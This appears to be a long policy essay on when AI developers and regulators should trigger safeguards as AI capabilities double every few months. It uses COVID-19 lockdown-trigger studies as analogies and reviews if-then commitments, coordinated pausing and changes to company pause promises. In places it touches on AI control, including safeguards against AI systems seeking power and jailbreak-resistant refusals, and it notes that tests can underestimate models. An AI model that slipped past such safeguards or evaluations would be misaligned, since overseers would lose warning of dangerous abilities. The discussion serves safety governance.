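The EU's two-week notice can start before release, but it depends on computing power, not on what the model can do. California's law has a similar weakness, because it defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier. If Kaplan counted computing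 the way the law does, some of the most capable models fall outside California's definition.

Anthropic's 30-day rule comes closest to being triggered by a measured capability. Its trigger is a judgement about risk, which test results can inform, and it covers internal models. But it requires only a published analysis, from which outsiders can learn about the risk but which doesn't reduce it. Annual audits are more useful for checking whether a company follows its own rules than for keeping up with a capability that could grow almost sixfold between audits.

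### Written rules and actual practice

The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may also run tests outside their required schedules, so a written review interval does not show how often a company tests its models. A company with a six-month reporting cycle could be running automated tests every day. It could also delay the start of a 30-day deadline by putting off a formal finding. Outsiders usually see the date of a report but not the date of the finding behind it, so they cannot check whether the company met the deadline.

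About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to check whether the company followed its main procedures, but this review does not assess whether its safeguards work. Anthropic also asks external reviewers of its Risk Reports to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving a report. METR published its reviews of the August 2026 report in October and November, but outsiders do not know when METR received the report, so they cannot tell how long the work took.

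Some of the intervals may not be legally enforceable. California requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish under SB 53. Anthropic addresses that law in documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI addresses it in its *Frontier Governance Framework* and keeps the *Preparedness Framework* for its own approach. A company could therefore miss an interval in its voluntary policy without violating the framework it is legally required to follow.

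### How long rules take to make and change

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, with the Commission's power to enforce them following a year later. The 63 months from proposal to enforcement powers contain nine doublings at METR's long-run estimate of seven months per doubling. The comparison is a little unfair, because the original proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models and legislators added them during negotiations.

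American states have moved faster. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, about a year after its introduction. New York's RAISE Act will take effect about 22 months after its introduction in March 2025, or 4.7 doublings at the 4.7-month pace. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, but its audits begin at least 17 months later, long enough for 12-fold growth at that pace.

Companies can change their rules much more quickly. Anthropic replaced its whole policy in February 2026 and amended it four times in the next 134 days. Two of those amendments changed the threshold for automated AI research, which the company says "has proven difficult to operationalize". Under the latest, constant or slowing progress does not meet the threshold, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI.

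Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to its policy, and the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic doesn't have to publish a new version before the day it takes effect. It can therefore correct a bad threshold within weeks, but it can also relax a rule just before the rule would apply. In May 2025, eight days before it first applied its ASL-3 security standard, it excluded more kinds of insiders from the threats the standard had to protect against. OpenAI changes its framework less often, and took 16 months to replace the first version.

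### The case for slower review, and faster exceptions

A careful study can overturn conclusions drawn quickly from a test. OpenAI's o3 scored high on virology questions, which might have persuaded a regulator to act at once, but a 153-person trial found that AI assistance had no significant effect on whether novices completed the core laboratory work. Companies also need rules to stay stable long enough for them to plan months of engineering.

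Legal penalties also need time, because a company facing one should be able to see the evidence and reply to it. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026) describes the Commission's powers over companies, including fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But regulators do not have to use the same procedure for temporary protections as for penalties. A short delay to a release does far less harm than a wrongful fine, and a regulator can lift it if better evidence is reassuring.

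Legislators can speed up some decisions by delegating them. The AI Act lets the Commission change the compute threshold without a new law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then have three months to object, and either can extend that to six. If capabilities double every 4.7 months, they would grow 1.6-fold to 2.4-fold in that time, not counting the time to draft the change. The Commission also has a power better suited to a sudden jump in ability. It can designate an individual model below the threshold as a systemic risk, including after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

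California delegates less. Its Department of Technology will recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

Wasil and colleagues propose that the US government agree in advance on triggers for its emergency plans, and set up a unit to forecast dangerous capabilities and alert national security officials. They also want auditors inside AI companies, modelled on the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. An auditor with access to test results could warn the government on the day a result arrived, instead of waiting for a quarterly summary. The proposal also includes regular drills, which would show how long officials take to respond.

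## Designing a trigger that fires early enough

A trigger tied to measured capability could start a response sooner than most deadlines in company policies and laws, but its designer has to decide what to measure, what level should prompt action, and what the action should be. Epidemiologists faced the same choices in 2020, when several teams simulated rules that restricted contact once hospital numbers reached a set level. Austin, Texas, used one of these rules for at least a year.

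### Hospital admissions in Austin

In the spring of 2020, Austin's leaders wanted to know when to bring back a lockdown if infections rose again. In *Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges*, Duque, Morton and colleagues (2020) simulated a city that could switch between a lockdown that reduced transmission by 90% and a relaxed state that reduced it by 40%. The lockdown began when the seven-day average of new COVID-19 admissions rose above a trigger value. It ended when the average fell below the trigger and COVID-19 patients filled less than 60% of the beds available for them.

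The researchers searched for the triggers that would require the fewest days of lockdown while keeping the chance of running out of beds at 1% or less. They found triggers of 80 admissions a day until the end of September 2020 and 215 after that, which would mean about 135 days of lockdown by the end of September 2021. An arbitrary trigger of 50 would also have protected the hospitals, but it would have required more than 150 additional days of lockdown.

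The rule protected hospital capacity but little else. In the simulation, about 2,900 people died under it, compared with 81 under a continuous 555-day lockdown. It also depended on people at high risk reducing their exposure by 95%. If they reduced it by only 80%, the triggers had to fall to 30 and 110, and the city needed almost a year of lockdown.

The system in *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity* (Yang, Sürer and colleagues, 2021) has four stages in place of the two states. The mildest recommended masks and distancing, and the strictest was a stay-at-home order. The city moved up a stage when average daily admissions passed 10, 20 and 120, and had to spend at least two weeks in each stage. The table compares this rule with four others, using 300 simulations of each for the year from October 2020.

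| Rule | When the strictest stage began | Median days in that stage | Chance of running out of intensive-care beds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four stages, optimised for intensive care | Over 120 admissions a day | 14 | 2.7% |
| Two stages, optimised for intensive care | Over 90 admissions a day | 65 | 1.7% |
| Four stages, optimised for all hospital beds | Over 200 admissions a day | 0 | 20% |
| France's rule | COVID-19 patients in over 60% of intensive-care beds | 39 | 38% |
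| Harvard's reopening criteria | Over 25 new cases a day per 100,000 people | 42 | 0% |

France's rule led to more days of lockdown than the optimised four-stage rule and a much higher chance of running out of beds. Intensive-care beds fill only after patients have been infected, fallen ill and got worse, so a rule that waits for them to fill starts its strictest stage when many more patients are already on the way. The rule for all hospital beds failed because intensive care was the bottleneck. The two-stage rule could switch only between a lockdown and fairly mild limits. Adding one stage between these and another milder than both reduced the median lockdown from 65 days to 14, probably because tighter limits slowed the epidemic before the city needed a lockdown.

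Austin adopted the staged system in May 2020. In October, its hospitals lowered their estimate of the intensive-care beds available for COVID-19 patients from 331 to 200, and the researchers found that the two strictest stages should begin earlier. The city entered the strictest stage on 23 December, and the number of patients in intensive care peaked just below 200 on 12 January, so triggers designed for 331 beds might well have been too late. Austin's county had 73 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people by March 2021, compared with 161 in Texas as a whole, but the city differed from the rest of the state in too many ways to attribute the gap to the triggers.

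### Early, late and perfectly timed

Ferguson's group also tested triggers in the modelling it published on 16 March 2020 (Imperial College COVID-19 Response Team, 2020). In these simulations, Britain began social distancing and closed schools when new intensive-care cases passed a set number per week, and lifted these measures when weekly cases fell to a quarter of that number. If each infected person initially infected 2.4 others, a trigger of 400 cases a week led to 39,000 deaths over two years, with restrictions in force 71% of the time. A trigger of 60 led to 8,700 deaths, with restrictions in force 78% of the time. Acting much earlier therefore prevented more than three-quarters of the deaths for about a tenth more time under restrictions.

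That is a far better trade-off than in Austin, where a lower trigger added months of lockdown. The results probably differ because the two policies had different goals. Austin's optimised rule let the virus spread as fast as hospitals could handle, until an expected 79% of people had been infected, so slowing the spread meant restricting people for longer. The British policy was meant to keep infections low until a vaccine arrived, which required restrictions most of the time anyway. *COVID-19 Intervention Scenarios for a Long-term Disease Management*, a study of similar policies, also found that high triggers let cases overshoot the intended limit with little benefit to the economy. Safeguards for AI are closer to the British case. If capabilities keep growing, a developer will need the safeguards sooner or later, so a lower trigger mostly changes when they start.

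Optimising a trigger too finely is dangerous. *Optimal, near-optimal, and robust epidemic control* (Morris, Rossine and colleagues, 2020) derives the best way to lower an epidemic's peak with a single intervention of limited length. The optimal intervention holds infections steady for a while, then stops transmission completely. With parameters similar to those of COVID-19, a perfectly timed 28-day intervention reduces the peak from about 30% of the population infected at once to under 15%. If the same intervention starts a week late, the peak is barely lower than with no intervention.

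Infections in this model initially double about every five days, so starting a week late means a delay of roughly 1.4 doublings. For an AI developer whose models double in capability every 4.7 months, the same delay would be almost seven months. Starting a week early is also worse than perfect timing, because infections rebound when the intervention ends. But the rebound is smaller than the peak after a late start and leaves time to correct the mistake. Morris and colleagues also found that bad timing did much less harm when a weak measure reduced transmission by 25% throughout the epidemic.

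The argument against starting too early depends on the intervention having to end. A filter on a model's answers can stay on indefinitely, so the developer loses less by starting it early. A pause in training is more like a lockdown, because a company can probably keep it up for only a limited time.

British advisers had tried to time Covid restrictions this precisely. Until mid-March 2020 they recommended waiting until closer to the peak, partly because they thought the public might tire of restrictions, according to The Week's *Five things we learned from the Covid Inquiry report*. Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, later said scientists had been "wrong" to think they could apply measures precisely enough to produce a manageable wave, the BBC reported.

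Responding more strongly doesn't necessarily make up for responding late. Runge, Richardson and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling robust COVID-19 intensive care unit occupancy thresholds for imposing mitigation*, simulated an autumn wave in Chicago. Waiting seven days after intensive-care occupancy reached the trigger raised the chance of running out of beds by 10% to 60%, and tougher restrictions could not offset the increase. The trigger could be set as high as 60% of capacity when transmission rose modestly, but no higher than 40% when it rose more, even with strong restrictions.

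### What an AI trigger needs

The Austin researchers chose hospital admissions because case counts rose and fell with the amount of testing, and deaths came weeks after infection. For hacking, the closest equivalent to case counts is scores on public question sets, which are quick to get but can rise when the questions leak into training data. Recorded attacks are the equivalent of deaths. Success in long simulated attacks is probably the best equivalent of admissions, since it is close to the actual harm but can come before it.

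A trigger also has to be specific enough. In one simulation in *Modelling COVID-19 contagion*, England locked down whenever estimated national cases exceeded 2,240 a day. Two short lockdowns, totalling 19 days, controlled the national epidemic, but Leicester still had an outbreak. Similarly, an index of general ability could stay below its trigger while a model became much better at hacking. Developers therefore need a separate trigger for each danger.

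Stages let a developer begin with measures that cost little. Yang and colleagues assumed that a day in each stage cost society ten times as much as a day in the stage below, so their optimised rule used the strictest stage sparingly. An AI developer could start by testing more often, then build safeguards, then restrict access and finally hold back the next model.

Switching a measure off needs its own rule. Austin's staged system used the same level for tightening and relaxing, with a two-week minimum to prevent it from flipping back and forth. The Imperial team used a lower level for relaxing. With a trigger of 60 cases, relaxing at a quarter of that level instead of three-quarters reduced deaths from 11,000 to 8,700 without changing the share of time under restrictions. AI time-horizon estimates are often wrong by a factor of two, so a second test of the same model could fall below the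 trigger by chance. One lower score is therefore a poor reason to remove a safeguard. Before removing one, a developer should ask for a more thorough study, or for evidence that the danger level is higher than it thought.

The danger level can change, as it did when Austin's hospitals lost capacity. Better-defended networks would let society tolerate models with more hacking ability, while a new way for attackers to make money from break-ins might have the opposite effect. If nobody updates the trigger, it will slowly stop matching the danger level.

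Finally, a trigger has to lead to a named action. Austin's orange stage meant no indoor dining, so restaurant owners knew what would happen when admissions passed 20 a day. An AI policy that only promises a "review" lengthens the lag, because someone still has to decide what to do. Painter's *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* describes a more definite approach, in which capability tests are used to set the levels at which a company must improve its information security.

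Some room for judgement is useful. Duque and colleagues thought triggers should "guide rather than dictate" policy, because an outbreak in one nursing home could push admissions over the limit without spreading through the city. Similarly, a model might pass a hacking test only because it found the solution online. But the developer should have to justify treating that result as an exception, because otherwise it could dismiss every inconvenient result.

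### Tripwires and cheaper tests

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposes "if-then commitments", under which a developer must have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability, and must delay the model if they are not. He calls the capability a tripwire. The safeguards have to be ready by the time a model reaches the tripwire, so the tripwire is a danger level, and the trigger for starting work on the safeguards has to come earlier.

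He suggests six tripwires:

- guiding a non-expert through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon that could cause a catastrophe
- helping a moderately resourced state develop far more damaging chemical or biological weapons
- raising such a state's hacking ability to the level of the top intelligence services
- greatly speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable new software flaws
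- making professional persuasion much more cost-effective
- automating or dramatically accelerating AI research

Karnofsky chose capabilities that might appear relatively soon, could plausibly cause at least tens of billions of dollars in damage, and might require safeguards that are hard to build. He sees no need for a tripwire if a safeguard is quick and cheap, because a developer can add it as soon as the risk seems at all plausible. He calls the list a sketch and expects further analysis to change it. He is married to Anthropic's president and discloses a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI.

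For each tripwire, Karnofsky describes a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice. For a biological weapon, novices would use the model to complete a safe laboratory task of similar difficulty. For state-level hacking, professionals from a moderately resourced programme would use the model to attack organisations that had agreed to take part. Because these tests are slow and expensive, he also proposes cheaper tests for skills that a model would need to pass them. If a model can't answer basic questions about growing a virus, it probably can't guide a novice through the whole process.

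A model that fails the cheap test is probably not dangerous, but one that passes may or may not be. The test therefore works well as an early trigger, with the developer having to do more once a model passes. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for companies well behind the leading developers, uses cheap tests this way. A company may rely on them as long as its models score substantially below both human experts and the leading models of, for example, early 2024. Once they no longer do, the company has to test them more thoroughly.

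One dangerous skill can also be an early sign of others. Karnofsky expects models to become good at AI research before they become good at research in fields such as robotics, because companies are trying hard to automate their own work and can check the results quickly. A developer could therefore treat a jump in AI research ability as a reason to test for research skills in other fields.

The main objection is that the simpler skill may not appear first. Barnett and Thiergart warn that the two skills might arrive together. One improvement in training could produce both, or a better way of using existing models could reveal both at once. Barnett and Thiergart also describe a model that might narrowly fail every test of a component skill, and so look safe, but then learn what it was missing from information in its instructions while attempting the full task.

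Karnofsky's version is harder to refute than a general hope that warning signs will come first, because a skill that a task requires can't appear after a model has mastered the task. But the skill can appear at the same moment, and a model may find a way to do the task without it. In AISI's simulated network attack, there was plenty of warning, as the average number of steps models completed rose for 18 months before any model finished all 32. There is no comparable record for biological weapons, so developers have less reason to count on early warning there. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can show "the latest point at which action must be taken", which is a good reason not to make a capability test the only trigger.

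### Other things that could set off a response

Training compute, elapsed time, forecasts and incidents can also serve as triggers, and each fails in a different way.

| Trigger | When it can start a response | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Capability test | When a test shows a set level | The test underestimates the model or has no hard enough tasks |
| Training compute | Before training begins | Better methods produce the same ability with less computing |
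| Elapsed time | On a fixed date | Capability grows more between dates when progress speeds up |
| Forecast | Before any model has the ability | The forecast assumes the wrong doubling time |
| Incident | After harm or a near miss | It comes too late for the first victims, or nobody notices |

Of these triggers, only a capability test directly measures what a model can do, so it should normally determine which safeguards the model needs. The others are more useful for deciding when to test. For example, a company plans a large training run in advance, so it can book testers at the same time. A fixed date ensures that somebody tests even if no other trigger has fired.

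Forecasts give the longest warning, but a small error in the doubling time can shift the predicted date by months. Suppose the best models have a time horizon of 3.4 hours. They would reach 12 hours in about 14 and a half months if the horizon doubles every eight months, but in about eight and a half months if it doubles every 4.7. A forecast is a good reason to begin cheap preparations, but developers still need to run the next test.

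Incidents are the worst first trigger, but they are good for catching what tests have missed. A government could learn about problems before they become formal incidents. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular interviews with employees of the leading AI companies and a hotline staffed by people who understand AI-related threats. An employee who has seen a model do something alarming may know about it months before a report appears, although some of these accounts will be mistaken or motivated by grudges.

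A rule that acts on whichever trigger fires first will miss fewer dangers than any single trigger, but will produce more false alarms.

### A danger level of 12 hours

Suppose models became dangerous at a 50% time horizon of 12 hours on hacking tasks. This number is illustrative, and nobody has established the real one. Suppose also that the total lag is 8.5 months, as in the earlier example. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, capability grows 3.5-fold during the lag, so the trigger has to be at about 3.4 hours. If the tests might underestimate the models by one doubling, the trigger has to be half that, or 1.7 hours.

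The table repeats the calculation for a doubling time of 3.45 months, and for a developer that needs only 4.5 months because it has built its safeguards in advance.

| Total lag | Doubling time | Trigger if tests are accurate | Trigger with one doubling of measurement error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 months | 4.7 months | 3.4 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 8.5 months | 3.45 months | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours |
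| 4.5 months | 4.7 months | 6.2 hours | 3.1 hours |
| 4.5 months | 3.45 months | 4.9 hours | 2.4 hours |

Allowing for measurement error lowers the trigger more than assuming the faster doubling time does. The allowance for error halves the trigger from 3.4 hours to 1.7, while the faster pace lowers it only to 2.2. At the slower pace, a developer that could halve its measurement error, measured in doublings, could tolerate more than two extra months of lag.

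The policy also has to state how much compute a model may use during testing. GPT-5.3 Codex would have been just below a 3.4-hour trigger with the smaller of the two token budgets Lyptus tried, but at about three times the trigger with the larger one. The larger budget is the safer basis for a trigger because attackers can pay for it too.

### Early alarms and false alarms

The 1.7-hour trigger assumes that the tests underestimate the models. If the tests are accurate, the safeguards will be ready 4.7 months before they are needed. The developer will have spent money early, its filters may have blocked some legitimate work, and customers may have waited for a model that was still safe. But if the trend continues, the models will eventually reach 12 hours and the safeguards will be needed.

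A false alarm happens when the test doesn't measure the danger, as may be true of the virology questions on which o3 beat most experts. A developer that reacts to such a score alone might keep safeguards in place for years against a danger that never arrives. Repeated false alarms can also make staff and customers less willing to accept the next restriction. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) presents tripwires partly as a way to avoid imposing difficult and expensive safeguards on models that don't pose the risk.

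The acceptable number of false alarms depends on the cost of the response. Karnofsky's standard is that a safeguard should prevent more expected damage than it costs, counting the benefits people lose when a useful model arrives late as part of the cost. Suppose a catastrophe would cause $100 billion in damage and a safeguard would certainly prevent it. A $100 million safeguard is worth having if the chance of the catastrophe is above 0.1%, while a delay that costs $10 billion requires a chance above 10%. Fairly weak evidence should therefore be enough for a developer to run extra tests or start engineering work, but holding back a model for a year should require much stronger evidence.

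In the 12-hour example, the developer could act in stages. At 1.7 hours, it could begin building safeguards, start testing every month, and agree in advance to restrict access if a later test passed a higher trigger. The developer would then restrict access at most a month and a half after a model crossed the higher trigger, with up to a month until the next test and two weeks to run it. The higher trigger could therefore be at 4.8 hours, rather than the 3.1 hours needed with tests every three months and a month to decide.

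The models would take seven months to get from 1.7 hours to 4.8. Even in the worst case, the safeguards would be ready a month and a half later, just as the restriction was due to begin. If the work stayed on schedule, customers might never notice the restriction, which would mostly protect against the engineers being late.

### When the burden of proof should shift

Developers usually treat a model as safe until a test shows that it has a dangerous ability. This is reasonable while tests can show that models are far below the danger level. It becomes risky when a conclusive study would take longer than models will take to reach that level.

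If a study of hacking took almost eight months, as the laboratory trial did, and ability doubled every 4.7 months, ability would grow a little over threefold before the results appeared. With a danger level of 12 hours, a developer that began the study when its models were at 3.8 hours would get the results just as the models became dangerous. If it then needed four months to build safeguards, it would have to begin the study at about 2.1 hours to have them ready in time. Once its models pass 2.1 hours, the developer should treat the threshold as crossed unless its tests can rule that out, and start building safeguards while the study continues.

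Karnofsky similarly argues that when a model passes a limit eval, the hardest kind of test, the developer should assume a strong possibility of danger and act on it. The model might still be harmless in the real world, but the developer has no practical way left to find out. Anthropic followed this kind of rule in May 2025, when it activated its ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 without having shown that the model needed them.

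Taken literally, though, "unless tests rule it out" is a standard no model can meet, because a test result is only a lower bound on ability. A workable rule has to define what counts as ruling it out. It might require a model to fail a test of a necessary skill by a wide margin, after evaluators had tried at least as hard as a well-funded attacker would to make it succeed. METR's comparison with models from early 2024 is another option, because people have used those models widely for years and their risks are better known, but it works only for models well behind the frontier.

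When a model counts as safe by default, a slow study lets the company keep selling it without extra protections. Shifting the burden of proof, so that the threshold counts as crossed by default, gives the company a reason to pay for a faster and more convincing study. It also gives the company a reason to prefer testers who don't try hard to find the dangerous ability, so someone outside the company should check how they tested the model.

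## Committing in advance to act

Setting a trigger does not guarantee that a company will act when a model reaches it. Suppose the danger level is twice the trigger, and managers spend two months after the trigger arguing about what to do. That delay uses up a quarter of the available time if capability doubles every eight months, but two-thirds if it doubles every three months, which leaves engineers one month to build safeguards. If the managers had agreed on a response a year earlier, engineers could have started as soon as the model reached the trigger.

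A company that decides early has less evidence, but waiting may not help much. Anthropic found that laboratory studies of biological risk take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the studies finish. When capabilities double every few months, a company has to decide in advance at least what it will do if the evidence is late or inconclusive.

### Why a sensible promise can be hard to keep

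In 1977, Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that the best plan can stop being the best choice when the time comes to carry it out, even if nothing unexpected has happened. Economists call this time inconsistency. In one of their examples, a government that wants nobody to build on a flood plain announces that it won't pay for flood defences. But once people have built houses there, protecting them is the better choice, so people who foresee this will build anyway.

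A promise to pause AI development has the same weakness. Suppose the promise is worth 10 units to a company because it attracts careful staff and reassures governments. The company thinks there is a one-in-five chance that it will ever have to pause. If it did, it would lose 50 but prevent harm that it values at 20, for a net loss of 30. The promise is worth making, because the expected loss is only 6. But if the trigger comes, the company already has its 10 and would lose 30 by keeping its word. Outsiders can do the same calculation, and if they conclude that the company won't pause, the promise stops reassuring anyone and the company no longer gains the 10.

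A company will find it harder to keep a promise to pause when a rival is close behind. It stands to lose more by pausing because customers may switch to the rival, and the pause prevents less harm because the rival may release an equally dangerous model anyway. The company will then keep its promise only if it would lose even more by breaking it, or if it can reduce its losses from pausing.

A company that considers the danger remote has little reason not to promise to pause. If it puts the chance of having to pause at one in fifty, its expected loss from promising is 0.6. A company's promise is therefore weak evidence of what it will do if it has to pause.

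### If-then commitments

In a 2025 talk, Painter, then METR's policy director, traced if-then commitments to work METR did in early 2023 with advisers including Paul Christiano. He said that under these commitments, a company that reaches a tripwire without the required safeguards halts further development until they are ready.

Painter likes this approach partly because it avoids the argument over how soon dangerous AI will arrive. People who think the danger is distant or imaginary shouldn't object, because if they're right, the company never has to do anything. He has also seen companies put more people and money into safety and security because of such policies, since a missing safeguard could delay the next model. Companies make these investments before any trigger is reached, so a promise can do some good even if the company later breaks it.

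Karnofsky gives three examples of safeguards hard enough to need such a commitment: refusals that users can't get around, strong protection for model weights, and a way to detect or prevent attempts by AI systems to gain power against people's wishes. He argues that companies should make commitments before research on thresholds is complete, because they aren't waiting for that research before building more capable models. In his sketch of tripwires, however, he leaves enforcement and accountability to others, and these are what a commitment needs most when it becomes expensive to keep.

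Extreme security is the hardest case. Painter says people disagree about whether a company can keep a determined state from stealing its models, and for how long. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND that describes its highest security standard as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from the national security community. A small company may struggle to meet even lower standards. Painter recalls hearing that a 30-person start-up might have to stop its research and put everyone to work on security.

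Suppose protection against the most capable state hackers took two years to build. If hacking ability doubled every 4.7 months, it would grow 34-fold in that time. With the illustrative danger level of 12 hours, a company would have to start building the protection when its models could manage only 21-minute tasks. If ability doubled every three months, the company would have to start when its models could manage only tasks of less than three minutes. The best models passed both levels long ago, so a trigger is no longer useful for this safeguard. The company has to start now or stop making its models more capable until the protection catches up.

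The warning may also be less clear than the formula assumes. METR once spent months designing AI research tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, and then found that models already did about as well as people did in their first two hours. Painter concluded that companies would soon struggle to argue that their models were not capable enough to do harm. He suggested that other triggers, such as incident reports or how heavily a company's researchers use AI, might have to replace some tests.

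### Coordinated pausing

A company that stops alone may lose its customers to a rival, but the loss is much smaller if the rivals stop too. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a way to arrange this in 2023:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and doesn't deploy it. The developer also pauses work on similar models, restricts access to any already in use, and stops publishing related research.
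3. The developer or an auditor notifies other developers, who take the same steps with their own similar models.
4. During the pause, the developer isolates the dangerous model, protects it from theft, investigates why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. Developers resume only after reaching agreed safety thresholds.

The scheme could be entirely voluntary, enforced only by public pressure. Alaga and Schuett also describe versions based on an agreement among developers, a contract under which one auditor tests everyone's models, or a legal duty to test and pause. Agreements between competitors could violate antitrust law, but having an auditor pass on the warning might reduce that risk.

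In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% thought companies should pause development if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But the question left out the difficult part, which is deciding what counts as sufficient. Alaga and Schuett want a very high threshold because a pause is so disruptive, but they also want to avoid missing a dangerous model. They don't specify the threshold or define which models are "similar". If nobody settles these questions beforehand, rivals will have to settle them in step 3, when each has a commercial reason to say its own model is different.

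Companies can make a pause less disruptive by planning for one. Alaga and Schuett suggest avoiding promises about release dates and lining up other work for computers that a pause would leave idle.

The scheme would also have to include every developer near the frontier, and participants would have to keep their frontier models closed. The best open-weight model is about five months behind the frontier in hacking, so if its developer did not join, that developer could catch up during a pause longer than five months.

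### What happened to the promises

Anthropic's 2023 policy had the clearest promise to stop. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the clause, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind.

The policy passed its main test in May 2025, when Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections. Anthropic considers the burden reasonable, though it had just narrowed the security standard. The activation is good evidence that advance promises can speed up preparation, but it doesn't show that Anthropic would have stopped training if the safeguards hadn't been ready.

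In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy. GovAI describes the old version as a commitment to pause. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", and promises to stay in line with them only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

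The company said it made the change because its thresholds had turned out to be more ambiguous than it expected, governments had moved slowly, and it might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. It also argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also cited "heightened competition". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

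This looks like time inconsistency, except that Anthropic changed the promise before it came due. The company acknowledges that the situation it feared, in which careful developers pause while others race ahead, had not yet arisen. It could also have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to meet easily, but it chose to admit the problem instead. That is more honest than breaking the promise at the last minute, but committing in advance is meant to rule out this kind of reconsideration. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong discussion, recalls Anthropic staff saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, as Odysseus had his crew bind him so he couldn't steer toward the Sirens. Semafor quotes a board member who used the same image to describe what the new policy avoids.

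Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think the company broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises worthless. This loss of trust was damaging, but it didn't lead Anthropic to restore the clause. The version that Anthropic still listed as current in December 2026 has the same structure.

OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's promises also depend partly on their rivals. OpenAI's 2023 framework barred releasing a model that remained at "High" risk after safeguards. The 2025 version lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but OpenAI must first acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework says the company's adoption of its protections may depend on whether others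 adopt similar ones.

| Promise | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023: pause training if safeguards fall behind | Dropped in February 2026 |
| Anthropic, 2023: stronger protections for models with dangerous biological ability | Kept in May 2025, with a narrower security standard |
| Anthropic, 2026: stay in line with its industry-wide recommendations | Conditional on relevant rivals doing the same |
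| OpenAI, 2025: no release of a High model without sufficient safeguards | In use since July 2025, with an exception for risky releases by rivals |
| OpenAI, 2025: halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards | OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, after building a model that might be Critical |
| Google DeepMind, 2025: protections at each critical capability level | May depend on what rivals do |

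OpenAI's promise about Critical models shows the danger of leaving details for later. OpenAI was still rewriting its framework after it announced Astra's hacking ability, so it knew which of its products the rules would affect as it wrote them.

Companies sometimes act without a binding promise. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met one of its non-binding safety goals almost three months early. The goal was to build an internal method that finds jailbreaks in its chemical and biological safeguards at least as well as all its bounty programme's participants combined. Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself, but the work would be useful to any company facing a short lag.

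On 30 November 2026, Anthropic also announced a six-week delay to its next model, in chief executive Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei might extend the delay if safety and security progress is unsatisfactory in January. Johnson describes a delay to the release, while ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) describes one to training. The difference matters because a delayed release protects the public while the company's internal capabilities may keep growing.

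The delay may have cost the company less than its arguments about competition imply. The company's shares rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). But that doesn't show that investors would accept a long pause, and the six-week delay lasted only about 0.3 doublings at a doubling time of 4.7 months.

### Pausing first or waiting for rivals

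A promise to pause only if rivals do seems easier to get, because no company has to stop alone. In November 2026, this became part of a dispute between AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving and blogger Scott Alexander.

Scott Alexander criticised a position he called SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that SURA's supporters think safety-minded companies must stop even if they expect the race to continue without them, and that these supporters have no plan for what happens then. Alexander's main concern is that this would remove the most careful companies and leave the others to build the most powerful AI.

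Alexander's first choice is a pause that everyone agrees to, including governments, and his second is a pause among the companies most concerned about safety. In a later reply, quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), he compares stopping alone to a country giving up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. Pace thinks a better comparison is a company that works on AI safety and then starts building a doomsday device because it considers itself more responsible than its competitor.

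In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) argues that Alexander attacked a weak version of the idea. In Irving's version, a leading company stops its capability research and moves the staff to safety and product work. If other companies don't follow, it resumes training. The company can define the pause around its own teams and projects, which is much simpler than agreeing on a definition with everyone else.

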